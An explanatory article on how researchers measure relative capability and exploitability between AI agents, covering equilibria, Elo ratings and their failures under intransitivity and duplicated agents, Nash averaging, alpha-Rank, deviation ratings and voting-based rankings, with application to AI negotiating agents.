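# Measuring relative capability and exploitability between interacting AI agents

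## What it means for one agent to be stronger than another

When two AI agents play a game, haggle over a price or trade goods, one often does better than the other. Researchers compare agents by rating them on past results, working out how badly each could lose to a perfect opponent, testing them with unfamiliar partners, or scoring them on standard tasks. These methods come partly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, and partly from chess and computer-game tournaments. They do not all measure the same thing, so an agent that leads on one measure can trail on another.

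### Games, strategies and equilibria

In this field, an agent is a system that chooses actions while interacting with others, such as a poker program or a language model that negotiates for a user. Its strategy is the rule, possibly involving chance, that determines what it does in every situation it might face. Always betting with an ace is one strategy, and betting with an ace with probability two-thirds is another. The payoff is what the agent gets at the end, in points, money or some other measure of how good the outcome is for the agent.

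In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins comes from the other's stack. Most dealings between people are general-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or both can lose. For example, if a seller will accept anything above $60 for a desk and a buyer will pay up to $100, a sale at any price in between leaves both better off, and both lose out if they fail to agree. The $40 between their limits is the surplus, the total gain from the deal compared with no deal.

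A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

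In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy does no worse on average than the equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies in general-sum games have no such guarantee. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who has learned one equilibrium perfectly will crash into a driver who has learned the other.

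Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves, and researchers sometimes test agents this way too. But self-play results don't show how strong an agent is in a zero-sum game where both players have the same options, because every agent, however weak, breaks even on average against its own copy.

### Four quantities that go by the name of strength

People who call one agent stronger than another may mean that it has greater general capability, so it does better at other kinds of work, such as answering questions or writing code. General capability rankings order models by measures from outside the agents' interaction, such as votes on chat answers, an index of benchmarks, or model size.

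Relative strength describes which of two agents wins when they compete, or how well an agent does on average against a particular pool of opponents. An Elo rating, the single number used to rate chess players, summarises such results.

A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent could gain against it than under equilibrium play. This worst-case measure is a property of the strategy alone, and no such opponent needs to exist. Exploitation is what one agent actually takes from another beyond a stated fairness baseline, so it depends on both agents.

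The baseline in rock-paper-scissors is clearly a draw, but a baseline for bargaining is harder to choose. For the desk, an even split of the surplus at a price of $80 looks fair. Suppose the seller's agent learns that the buyer owns a van. The seller no longer has to pay $20 for delivery, so the surplus grows to $60, and the agent then settles at $78. The buyer gains $22, which is $2 more than under the old deal but little more than a third of the new surplus. The agent has used its ability both to enlarge the surplus and to take most of the increase. It has exploited the buyer relative to an even split of the new surplus, but not relative to the old deal.

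### Three agents at rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the quantities can differ. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One agent always plays paper, one always plays rock, and one plays each of the three moves with equal probability. The numbers are average payoffs per round to the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Against paper | Against rock | Against the even mixer | Average against the other two | Loss to a best response |
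|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0 | +1 | 0 | +½ | 1 |
| Always rock | −1 | 0 | 0 | −½ | 1 |
| Even mixer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper has the best average in this pool, but it is as exploitable as an agent can be, since an opponent who plays scissors beats it every round. Rock is equally exploitable and has the worst average. The even mixer can't be exploited, because it wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent. For the same reason, it has no advantage over rock, even though paper beats rock every round.

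Also, paper's lead depends as much on the pool as on paper itself. If a fourth agent that always plays scissors joins the pool, every agent averages zero.

The table does not reflect an agent's general capability. A language model that can prove theorems and a one-line program both earn zero if they mix evenly.

Exploitability does set bounds on exploitation in a two-player game of this kind, where the players have the same options and break even at equilibrium. Write u(A,B) for what agent A wins from agent B per round on average, and e(A) and e(B) for their exploitabilities. A cannot win more from B than B's worst possible opponent would, and cannot lose more to B than it would to its own worst possible opponent. Hence

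−e(A) ≤ u(A,B) ≤ e(B).

When paper plays rock, the bounds are −1 and 1, and the result is 1, the upper bound. When the even mixer plays rock, the bounds are 0 and 1, and the result is 0, the lower bound. An observer who knows how exploitable rock is therefore knows how much an opponent could win from it, but not whether a given opponent will win anything.

The same limit appears in poker. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent trained to profit from weak play, and reports its results against weak opponents separately from those against a computed equilibrium player. In Leduc Hold'em, a much simplified form of poker, the agent nearly broke even with the equilibrium player. It improved most over a baseline agent against the most exploitable opponents, such as a "maniac", and could win almost nothing from cautious ones.

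### What happens when the opponents learn

The three agents above have fixed strategies, but real opponents often change theirs, and this can reverse a ranking. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 1,000-round matches among 43 programs from two contests held around 2000. Many of the programs look for patterns in the opponent's past moves. Against them, always playing paper, the top strategy in the pool of three, lost an average of 613.5 points per match, while mixing evenly averaged 0.00.

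The better programs also rank differently by average result than by worst case. Phasenbott won 232 points per match on average but lost 112 to the opponent in the pool that suited it least. Biopic won only 196 on average, but its worst loss was 37. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither number is enough alone, and propose a combined score that subtracts the worst loss from the average, which puts Biopic ahead, 160 to 121. They acknowledge that weighting the two equally is a choice. Phasenbott is the better choice for someone who expects ordinary opponents, but not for someone who expects an opponent to study the program first.

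They also entered an agent built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It averaged 201 points, while Greenberg, the hand-written program that won the second contest and can only play rock-paper-scissors, averaged 288. This is a clear example of a system with broader abilities getting worse results, but Chinchilla dates from 2022, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would do.

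Before any match took place, Darse Billings, who ran the original contests, barred the evenly mixing player in the online thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999). He told potential entrants that they should not want to enter it anyway, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He called such play optimal and contrasted it with maximal play, which tries to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Maximal play is always risky, because a program that departs from the even mix to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself.

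Billings also planned two ways of picking a winner. In a round robin, the size of each victory would count, which favours the program that beats weak opponents by the most. In an elimination format, the lowest finishers would drop out until only strong programs remained, and a program could win by beating all the others narrowly. Both are reasonable definitions of "strongest", but the same program might not satisfy both.

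Tim Dierks submitted an unofficial entry that reverse-engineered the contest's random-number generator, predicted the evenly mixing player's every move and beat it 100% of the time. The even mix is unexploitable as a strategy, but the program meant to play it was as exploitable as always-rock because its "random" moves came from a formula. A proof that a strategy is unexploitable applies to an agent only to the extent that the agent carries out that strategy.

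Exploitability is an even weaker guide to strength in games with more than two players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers compete for control of Europe. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) treats results against human players as the most important measure of its agent, but also reports exploitability because people might learn to beat an agent they meet often. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that an agent could have low measured exploitability and still be bad at Diplomacy. Seven copies of the agent could all play moves fixed in advance and unite to crush anyone who deviates, so a lone exploiter would gain little against them.

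### Why measure the gap in advance

Agents of unequal strength have begun to bargain for people and firms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), drawing partly on vendors' own pages, reports that Walmart uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Consumers have such tools too, and the Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Meta's assistant, Muse, offered to phone an internet provider and ask for the retention team to try to lower the bill.

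There are already signs that people with weaker agents get worse deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises simulated sales in which buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent matched the seller's, while sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. A buyer could easily overlook a 2% difference on one purchase. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among the company's employees, people with the weaker of two models got worse prices and did not seem to notice. If people cannot tell that they got a worse deal, complaints will not reveal the problem, and somebody has to check for it beforehand.

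AI safety researchers have a broader version of the same worry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers test their systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with one another. It warns that more powerful agents, or simply more numerous ones, might out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones in ways that are hard to capture in regulation. Developers also have a motive to build such agents, since an agent that can learn another's weaknesses over repeated interactions could be very valuable to its owner. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) argues that this differs from older digital divides because the agents compete directly, for instance by bargaining against each other.

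Some proposed remedies assume that relative capability can be measured. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a credential scheme in which a person's agent would deal only with agents of similar capability. The credential would need a capability score. If that score comes from a chat ranking, and chat rankings turn out not to predict which agent would prevail over another, the credential certifies the wrong thing and may make people less wary.

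Early evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents capture more of a deal's value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 language models and measured capability by ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on chat answers. More capable agents enlarged the joint surplus and extracted more from weaker counterparts. Liang and Xu agree that capability raises the value a deal creates. But in their experiments, which company made a model predicted who captured that value more reliably than the model's capability rank did, and one highly capable model was the weakest seller when it faced other companies' models.

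So it is an open question which measures, taken before two agents meet, predict how much one will take from the other. General capability rankings are the easiest candidates to obtain, because they already exist for most models a person could use. The alternatives take more work, because someone has to run the matches, compute or train the worst-case opponent, or find partners that the agent has never seen.

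## What an Elo rating measures and when it mispredicts

Many rankings of AI agents, including LMArena's chat ranking, use some form of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players. The difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The system assumes that one number per agent is enough to predict results, and most of its wrong predictions come from that assumption.

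### The formula and the fit

If agents A and B have ratings r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that A beats B is

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r(A) − r(B))/400)).

An Elo prediction depends only on the difference between two agents' ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating changes no prediction. The predicted odds are 10^(gap/400) to 1 in favour of the higher-rated agent, where the gap is the difference in ratings. A gap of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%, and a gap of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64%.

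After a game, A's new rating is

r(A) + K × (S − p(A,B)),

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and K sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Elo's own updates used a K of 16 or 32, according to Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and K is 32. A win earns A 11.5 points and a loss costs it 20.5. If A really does win 64% of the games, these gains and losses cancel out on average. If A wins more often than that, its rating rises until the prediction matches the results.

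Researchers who already have a batch of results can fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a positive strength and sets A's chance of beating B to A's share of their combined strength. This is the Elo formula in another form, with strength equal to 10^(rating/400). Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Balduzzi and colleagues show that, when all pairs play equally often, this is equivalent to matching each agent's predicted total wins to its actual total. Predictions for individual pairings can still differ from the actual results, because many different tables of results have the same totals.

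### Why ten tries are worth 400 points

An agent can have a higher rating than another because it makes more attempts, even if it is no better at each one. Suppose two copies of the same agent work on a puzzle with a numerical score. One copy makes n independent tries and submits the best, while the other makes a single try. If no two of the n + 1 scores are equal, each is equally likely to be the highest. The first copy produced n of them, so it wins with probability n/(n + 1), or odds of n to 1. With ten tries, the odds are ten to one, which corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo points.

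*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves the general version. The best of n tries beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), so every tenfold increase in sampling adds 400 Elo points and every doubling adds about 120. The gain is the same whether the best try is far better than a typical one or only slightly better, because Elo depends on who wins and not on the margin.

They compared this result with the performance of four coding agents on fourteen open-ended tasks, with up to 100 million tokens per session (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the pooled results, all four gained less than that at the largest budgets, so at that stage fresh starts would have added more than continuing a session.

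An agent's rating therefore depends partly on how much computing its owner pays for. The result applies only loosely to bargaining, because an agent can draft ten offers but can't tell which is best until the other side replies, and by then it has already made one.

### Three agents that no set of ratings fits

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the ranking is obvious but Elo gets the probabilities wrong. Agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two win rates correspond to rating gaps of 35 and 14 points, so A should be 49 points above C and beat it about 57% of the time. But a 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 382 points. Perhaps C has a weakness that A can exploit and B can't.

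If every pair plays equally often, the best fit puts A 122 points above B, and B 99 points above C. It predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C 78% of the time. The fit ranks the agents correctly, but each probability is off by about 12 percentage points. The errors are the same size because the fit has to match each agent's total wins, so any wins it adds for A against B must be subtracted from A's wins against C. The fit therefore overstates the stronger agent's advantage in the two close contests and understates it in the lopsided one, which matters most to someone worried about exploitation.

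According to Balduzzi and colleagues, Elo ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities in a pool of agents if and only if, for every three agents A, B and C, the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A multiply to 1. In the example, the product is about 0.15.

Elo can even rank players in the wrong order, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo* with a family of three-player games. Suppose D beats both E and F 55% of the time, and E beats F 90% of the time. D is favored against both opponents, but E wins more games in total because it beats F so often. If each pair plays the same number of games, the Elo fit puts E about 60 points above D and predicts that D will beat E only 41% of the time. E's higher rating reflects a real ability to beat a weak opponent more reliably than D does. The ratings are therefore a correct guide to which agent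 would do more damage to F, but a misleading one to who would win between D and E.

### Cycles

Elo ratings also mispredict when results form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Researchers call this intransitivity. No single number per agent can represent it, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair, although every result is certain.

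Cycles also occur among serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two variants of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which proposes moves. The value variant beat the policy variant 70% of the time, the policy variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, giving the policy variant a 59% chance against the value variant and the value variant a 58% chance against Zen.

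### Copies, and who plays whom

A cycle also makes ratings easy to distort. If a second copy of the agent that always plays rock is added, and every pair plays equally often, paper has two opponents that it beats and one that it loses to. Its rating rises to about 92 points above rock and 183 above scissors, even though no agent has changed its strategy. The fit then predicts that paper will beat scissors 74% of the time, but paper always loses to scissors.

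Copies can also distort Elo's predictions where there is no cycle. In the example of A, B and C, Lanctot and colleagues put ten copies of B into the pool. The predicted chance that A beats C falls from 78% to about 63%, although the true figure is still 90%. Games against copies of B far outnumber the games between A and C, so they largely determine the fit. With more and more copies, the prediction would approach 57%, which is the result of adding the small rating gaps between A and B and between B and C. Several versions of one model that play alike would have much the same effect as exact copies, so a developer could shift a ranking by entering more of them.

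Copies matter because they change how often each kind of opponent meets the others. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that the final ratings depend on the schedule of games whenever the condition on the odds fails. The proof uses schedules with no closed loops, where the ratings can fit every game exactly. Applying the proof to A, B and C gives the predictions in the last three rows below.

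| Schedule | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| All pairs play equally often | 67% | 64% | 78% |
| A and C never meet | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| B and C never meet | 55% | 88% | 90% |
| A and B never meet | 89% | 52% | 90% |

In each of those three rows, the only wrong prediction is for the two agents that never played each other, so no amount of data from the other pairings would reveal it. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that a fixed schedule leads to exactly one set of final ratings, as long as the games connect all the agents. Stable ratings are therefore no evidence that the predictions are right.

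### How much intransitivity real games contain

Cycles are easy to construct in most complicated games. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy uses its early moves to signal its identity and read its opponent's, then plays to win or lose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play Go like this, so the proof shows that cycles exist but not that they are common among agents anyone would build.

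To find out how common they are, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine real games. For most, they generated about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. They then sorted each pool into layers. The top layer consists of the agents that take part in an equilibrium of the whole pool. They removed those agents, found the equilibrium of the rest, and repeated this until no agents were left. A large layer means many agents of similar strength counter one another.

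The layers were small at the top and bottom and largest in the middle, like the spinning top in the paper's title. Very strong agents differ mainly in skill, as do very weak ones, while agents of middling strength have many styles that beat some rivals and lose to others. If this is right, Elo should predict results best for agents that are far apart in strength or near the top of a game, and worst for middling agents of similar strength.

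Records of human play have the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds it in games from two online chess sites, both by measuring layers, which are never much larger than 50, and by counting three-way cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where the layers shrink as ratings move away from the middle.

Bertrand and colleagues fitted a rating model that can represent cycles to human results, using only pairs of players who had met. In a dataset of 4.7 million games among elite players on the chess site Lichess, the main pattern contained no cycles once they kept only pairs that had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II tournament results looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the spinning top, since these players are all near its upper end, where cycles should be rare, but it is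 weak evidence about ordinary players.

Some games don't fit this pattern. In Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among several battlefields, the layers keep growing towards the top, because stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the spinning top belongs to games that people enjoy, where practice pays off and there are many styles to try. Game theorists invented Blotto to study rather than to play for fun. The finding gives little reason to expect bargaining to have the same shape, because haggling wasn't designed to be fun either and the games studied are all zero-sum.

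### What an LMArena rating measures

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, applies this method outside games. Two language models answer the same prompt, a person votes for the better answer, and the vote counts as a win for that model. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a rating that aggregates crowd-sourced preferences between responses. The two models never interact, so neither can see the other's answer or lose anything to the other. A gap of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time.

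A rating based on votes can predict bargaining performance only if the traits that win votes tend to accompany those that win concessions. Some abilities, such as following a long conversation or doing arithmetic correctly, plausibly help with both. But agreeableness may win votes while leading a model to give too much away. Both effects could be present at once, so bargaining results are needed to determine which is larger.

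For a rating to predict bargaining outcomes well, those outcomes must also depend mainly on a difference in strength. If they depend on particular match-ups, even a rating fitted to bargaining games will predict them poorly. Liang and Xu found that a model's maker was a better predictor of who captured value than its capability rank was, which suggests that match-ups could matter a good deal.

Elo also requires a rule for deciding who won. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* that Elo estimates win probabilities in two-player, symmetric games with a constant total payoff. A negotiation between a seller and a buyer doesn't meet these conditions, because the two have different roles and the total depends on whether they reach a deal and how good it is. Researchers can handle the roles by having each agent play both, but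 the varying total is harder. They could count whoever gets more than half the surplus as the winner, but they would still have to decide how to score a failed negotiation, in which both sides lose out.

Even a perfect forecast of who wins would leave out how much they win. Take the desk from the previous section, with a surplus of $40 and an even split at $80. A seller's agent that always gets $81 wins every time, so no finite rating gap can match its record, yet it gets only $1 more than an even split. Another agent gets $95 in 60% of its sales and $75 in the rest. Its record corresponds to a gap of only 70 points, but it averages $7 more than an even split. Researchers have to estimate how rating gaps translate into dollars from actual bargaining, as the studies that use LMArena ratings as a predictor do.

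### The case for using Elo anyway

Elo's main advantage is that it needs relatively few games. A pool of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and measuring each pair separately would take a great many games, whereas Elo estimates only 100 ratings. Once a new agent has played a few rated opponents, the formula predicts its results against the agents it hasn't played. The table above shows how badly such predictions can fail, but the alternative is often no prediction at all. Hamilton and colleagues propose a measure of intransitivity that would indicate when Elo's predictions may fail, but it needs results for every pair, which Elo users usually lack. They have tested it only on simulated rock-paper-scissors.

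Elo works very well when its assumption holds. Bertrand and colleagues simulated a range of games, hid some of the pairings and tested how well several methods predicted them. In a game built to satisfy the Elo formula, Elo's predictions were almost perfect. When they mixed in a cyclic component with a weight of one quarter, the typical error rose to about 10 percentage points, and in a purely cyclic game it was about 28 points. Replacements such as Nash averaging, which rates agents against an equilibrium of the pool, avoid some of these failures but have other drawbacks.

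An error of 10 percentage points in Elo's predicted chance of winning matters more when the two ratings are close. An agent rated 400 points ahead has a predicted 91% chance, and it is still a heavy favourite if the true figure is 81%. An agent rated 20 points ahead has a predicted 53% chance, so the same error can make it the underdog.

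## Ratings built from equilibria and voting rules

Elo ratings are unreliable when results depend on particular match-ups, or when one kind of opponent appears too often. Several later methods are designed to avoid these problems by using the full table of results between agents. Most treat the table as a two-player game in which each player picks an agent and receives that agent's score.

### Splitting the table in two

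Balduzzi and colleagues separate the part of the table that one rating per agent can capture from the part that it can't. Take agents A, B and C from the previous section, with their true gaps of 35 points between A and B, 14 between B and C, and 382 between A and C. Averaging each agent's gaps over the whole pool, with zero for the agent against itself, gives ratings of 139 for A, −7 for B and −132 for C. (The Elo fit differs slightly, because it matches total wins rather than average gaps.)

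These ratings predict gaps of 146 points for A against B, 125 for B against C and 271 for A against C. Subtracting these predictions from the true gaps leaves −111, −111 and +111. In these remainders, C has a 111-point edge over B, B over A and A over C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every table of this kind is the sum of a rating part and a cyclic part, and Elo can predict all the results only if the cyclic part is zero.

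Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, adds terms for the cyclic part. In the simplest version, each agent has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y. The predicted log-odds that A beats B (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

r(A) − r(B) + x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B).

If x and y are zero for every agent, the formula is ordinary Elo. For the three Go programs in the previous section, the new formula gives AlphaGo's value variant a 72% chance against the policy variant, the policy variant a 98% chance against Zen, and the value variant a 46% chance against Zen. All three predictions are within six percentage points of the true figures. The predicted favourite is correct in every pairing, whereas Elo's was wrong in two of the three.

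The extra numbers improve predictions for individual pairings but don't rank the agents. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) point out that copies of an agent can still distort the fit.

### Nash averaging, step by step

Balduzzi and colleagues' other method, Nash averaging, gives each agent a single rating that doesn't change when copies of agents are added. The table applies it to four invented agents playing a zero-sum game for money. The first four columns of numbers show the average dollars per game that the agent on the left wins from each opponent.

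| Agent | P | Q | R | W | Average against the others | Average with five copies of Q | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | +1 | −3 | +2 | 0 | +0.57 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +0.43 | 1/2 | 0 |
| R | +3 | −2 | 0 | +8 | +3 | +0.14 | 1/6 | 0 |
| W | −2 | −2 | −8 | 0 | −4 | −2.86 | 0 | −3 |

The first step is to let two players each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, and to pay them according to the table. (Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds of winning instead of dollars, but the procedure is the same.)

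The second step is to find a Nash equilibrium of this game. W gets no weight, because P does better than W against every opponent. P, Q and R form a cycle, with equilibrium weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Against this mix, P wins $1 half the time and loses $3 a sixth of the time, which averages to zero. Q and R also average zero, so neither player can gain by changing their mix.

When a table has several equilibria, the third step is to take the one with maximum entropy, which is unique and spreads the weight as evenly as possible.

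Finally, each agent's rating is its average payoff against the equilibrium mix. No agent beats that mix on average, so no rating is above zero, and every agent with positive weight in it is rated zero.

Now suppose somebody adds four more copies of Q. In the ranking by ordinary average, R drops from first to third because it loses to Q, and P rises from third to first because it beats Q. At equilibrium, however, the five copies split Q's old weight, with a tenth each, so every agent faces the same mix of play as before and every Nash average stays the same.

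Nash averages can still change abruptly. If R's advantage over P shrank from $3 to one cent, P, Q and R would still form a cycle and their ratings would tie. If R instead lost to P by one cent, P would beat everybody and get all the weight. Q's rating would then fall from zero to −$1, although none of Q's results had changed. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of jump, which matters in practice because estimates from a limited number of games can easily be off by a cent.

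### Why humans tied with the best Atari programs

Nash averaging can also rate agents on tasks, if one player chooses agents and the other chooses the tasks on which they do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores on 54 Atari games for 20 agents, including a human baseline and a program that acted randomly. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The human baseline tied for first place with the best programs, although programs had appeared better than people on this benchmark. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs of the time and too few that tested specifically human skills.

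But a tie for first place is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Nash averaging automatically ties all agents with positive weight. When Lanctot and colleagues ran it on eight Atari programs, only four of the 54 games had any weight. When they added human scores and a random agent, four games again had all the weight, but only Breakout was in both sets. The human baseline joined the tie for first, and one of the programs dropped out. So the result depends heavily on a few games and on which agents are compared.

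### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank replaces the two calculating players with a model of evolution. For a game between two players with the same options, imagine a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally someone tries a different one, which either takes over the population or dies out. An agent's score is the share of time, in the long run, that the population uses it. According to the formula that Rowland and colleagues give, a newcomer that earns Δ more than the incumbent takes over with probability

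(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

where m is the size of the population and α is the strength of selection. When α is very large, better newcomers always take over and worse ones never do.

Under strong selection, the agents P, Q and R in the table above each make up the whole population a third of the time, and W's share is zero. The shares are equal because they depend only on who beats whom, not on the margin. They also depend on the number of copies of each agent. With five copies of Q, R is replaced five times as quickly as before, and P's share rises from 1/3 to 5/11.

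Alpha-Rank also works for many-player and general-sum games, with a separate population for each role. But it needs a lot of data when agents' payoffs are close. In Rowland and colleagues' guarantee for strong selection, halving the smallest payoff difference quadruples the number of games needed.

### Ratings for games in which both sides can gain

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover bargaining. A general-sum game can have many equilibria, as with the two drivers on a narrow road, and each equilibrium could give the agents different ratings. These equilibria are also hard to compute.

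*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser kind of equilibrium instead. A mediator draws a combination of agents, one for each player, from a published probability distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by opting out in advance and always using one fixed agent. An agent's rating is its average payoff when the mediator picks it. These ratings are much easier to compute, but adding copies of an agent can still change them.

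*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes that weakness. It rates an agent by how much a player would lose by opting out and always using that agent. The method chooses the mediator's probabilities to make the smallest of these losses as large as possible. It records that loss as the agent's rating, holds it fixed, and repeats the procedure for the remaining agents. The ratings are unique, and adding copies of an agent doesn't change them. In two-player zero-sum games, they match Nash averaging up to a constant.

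This would suit a negotiation between language models. One player would choose the seller's model and the other the buyer's, and the payoffs would be each side's gain in dollars, or zero for both if they fail to agree. This setup handles the unequal roles and varying total gain that make bargaining awkward to rate with Elo.

So far, though, the tests on language models have measured the quality of their answers. Marris, Liu and colleagues built a three-player game from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task and gains when the task separates the two models. Four models from 2024 tied for first place, and each was particularly good at a different task.

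In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on 17 models and 500 prompts. They added copies of prompts on which the top model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen far after 250 copies, but it still ranked first by the equilibrium ratings after 500 copies. The same model also judged the answers, so bias towards its own answers may partly explain why it ranked first. The stability of its rank is more convincing, because the equilibrium ratings are designed to ignore exact copies whoever the judge is.

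### Voting rules

Voting methods ignore the size of scores. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents, then use rules from voting theory to combine the rankings. This avoids comparing points in one game with seconds in another.

An agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner, and it is natural to require that a rating system rank it first. Elo doesn't always do this. In the previous section, it ranked the Condorcet winner D below E. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same failure with five votes. Two voters rank X first, Y second and Z third, while the other three rank Z first, X second and Y third. Z beats both X and Y by three votes to two. But X wins seven pairwise comparisons in total and Z only six, so Elo puts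 X first.

One solution is to choose the ranking that disagrees with the voters on as few pairs as possible, but 16 agents can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways. Soft Condorcet optimisation avoids searching through these rankings by giving each agent a rating and adjusting the ratings gradually. For each pair of agents a voter ranks, the method adds a penalty close to zero if the ratings agree with the voter by a wide margin and close to one if they disagree by a wide margin. The ratings with the smallest total penalty always put a Condorcet winner first, if there is one.

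Lanctot, Larson and colleagues tested the method on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy. Each game has seven players, which makes 21 pairs to put in order. On held-out games, the method got an average of 8.10 pairs wrong, slightly fewer than Elo's 8.34. A variant averaged 8.05 but lacks the guarantee about Condorcet winners.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses alpha-Rank to order the candidate algorithms within each game. It then treats each game as a voter and merges the orderings with soft Condorcet optimisation.

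### What happens to weak opponents

Equilibrium ratings have a serious defect as predictors of exploitation. R takes $8 a game from W, four times as much as P or Q does, yet the three have the same Nash average. If R took $80 instead, they would still tie. An equilibrium never gives weight to an agent that is strictly worse than another against every opponent, so results against such an agent cannot affect the other agents' ratings. But these are the opponents that a stronger agent is most likely to exploit.

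The previous section's example of D, E and F is more extreme. D is the favourite by the same margin against E and F, so it gets all the weight, and E and F are rated only by their results against D. They tie, although E beats F 90% of the time and Elo rated E higher.

Equilibrium ratings do contain some information about potential victims. W's rating of −3 means that it loses 3 on average against the equilibrium mix of strong agents. Someone thinking of using W would learn that it is likely to lose, but not that R is the opponent to avoid.

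Voting methods can account for weak opponents, since every match can count as a vote. But they leave out the size of each win, so R's $8 win over W counts the same as P's $2 win.

Defenders of equilibrium ratings can reply that the ratings were designed to find the strongest agents and that they ignore weak opponents by design. Balduzzi and colleagues list this as an advantage: "Easy tasks or poorly performing agents will not bias the results." Marris, Lanctot and colleagues argue that opponents in practice will favour their strongest strategies. That is reasonable for a tournament, where entrants try hard to find the best program, but much less plausible for consumers, who may use whatever agent came with their phone. In Anthropic's trial market, people with the weaker model seemed unaware that they were getting worse prices, so they had little reason to switch.

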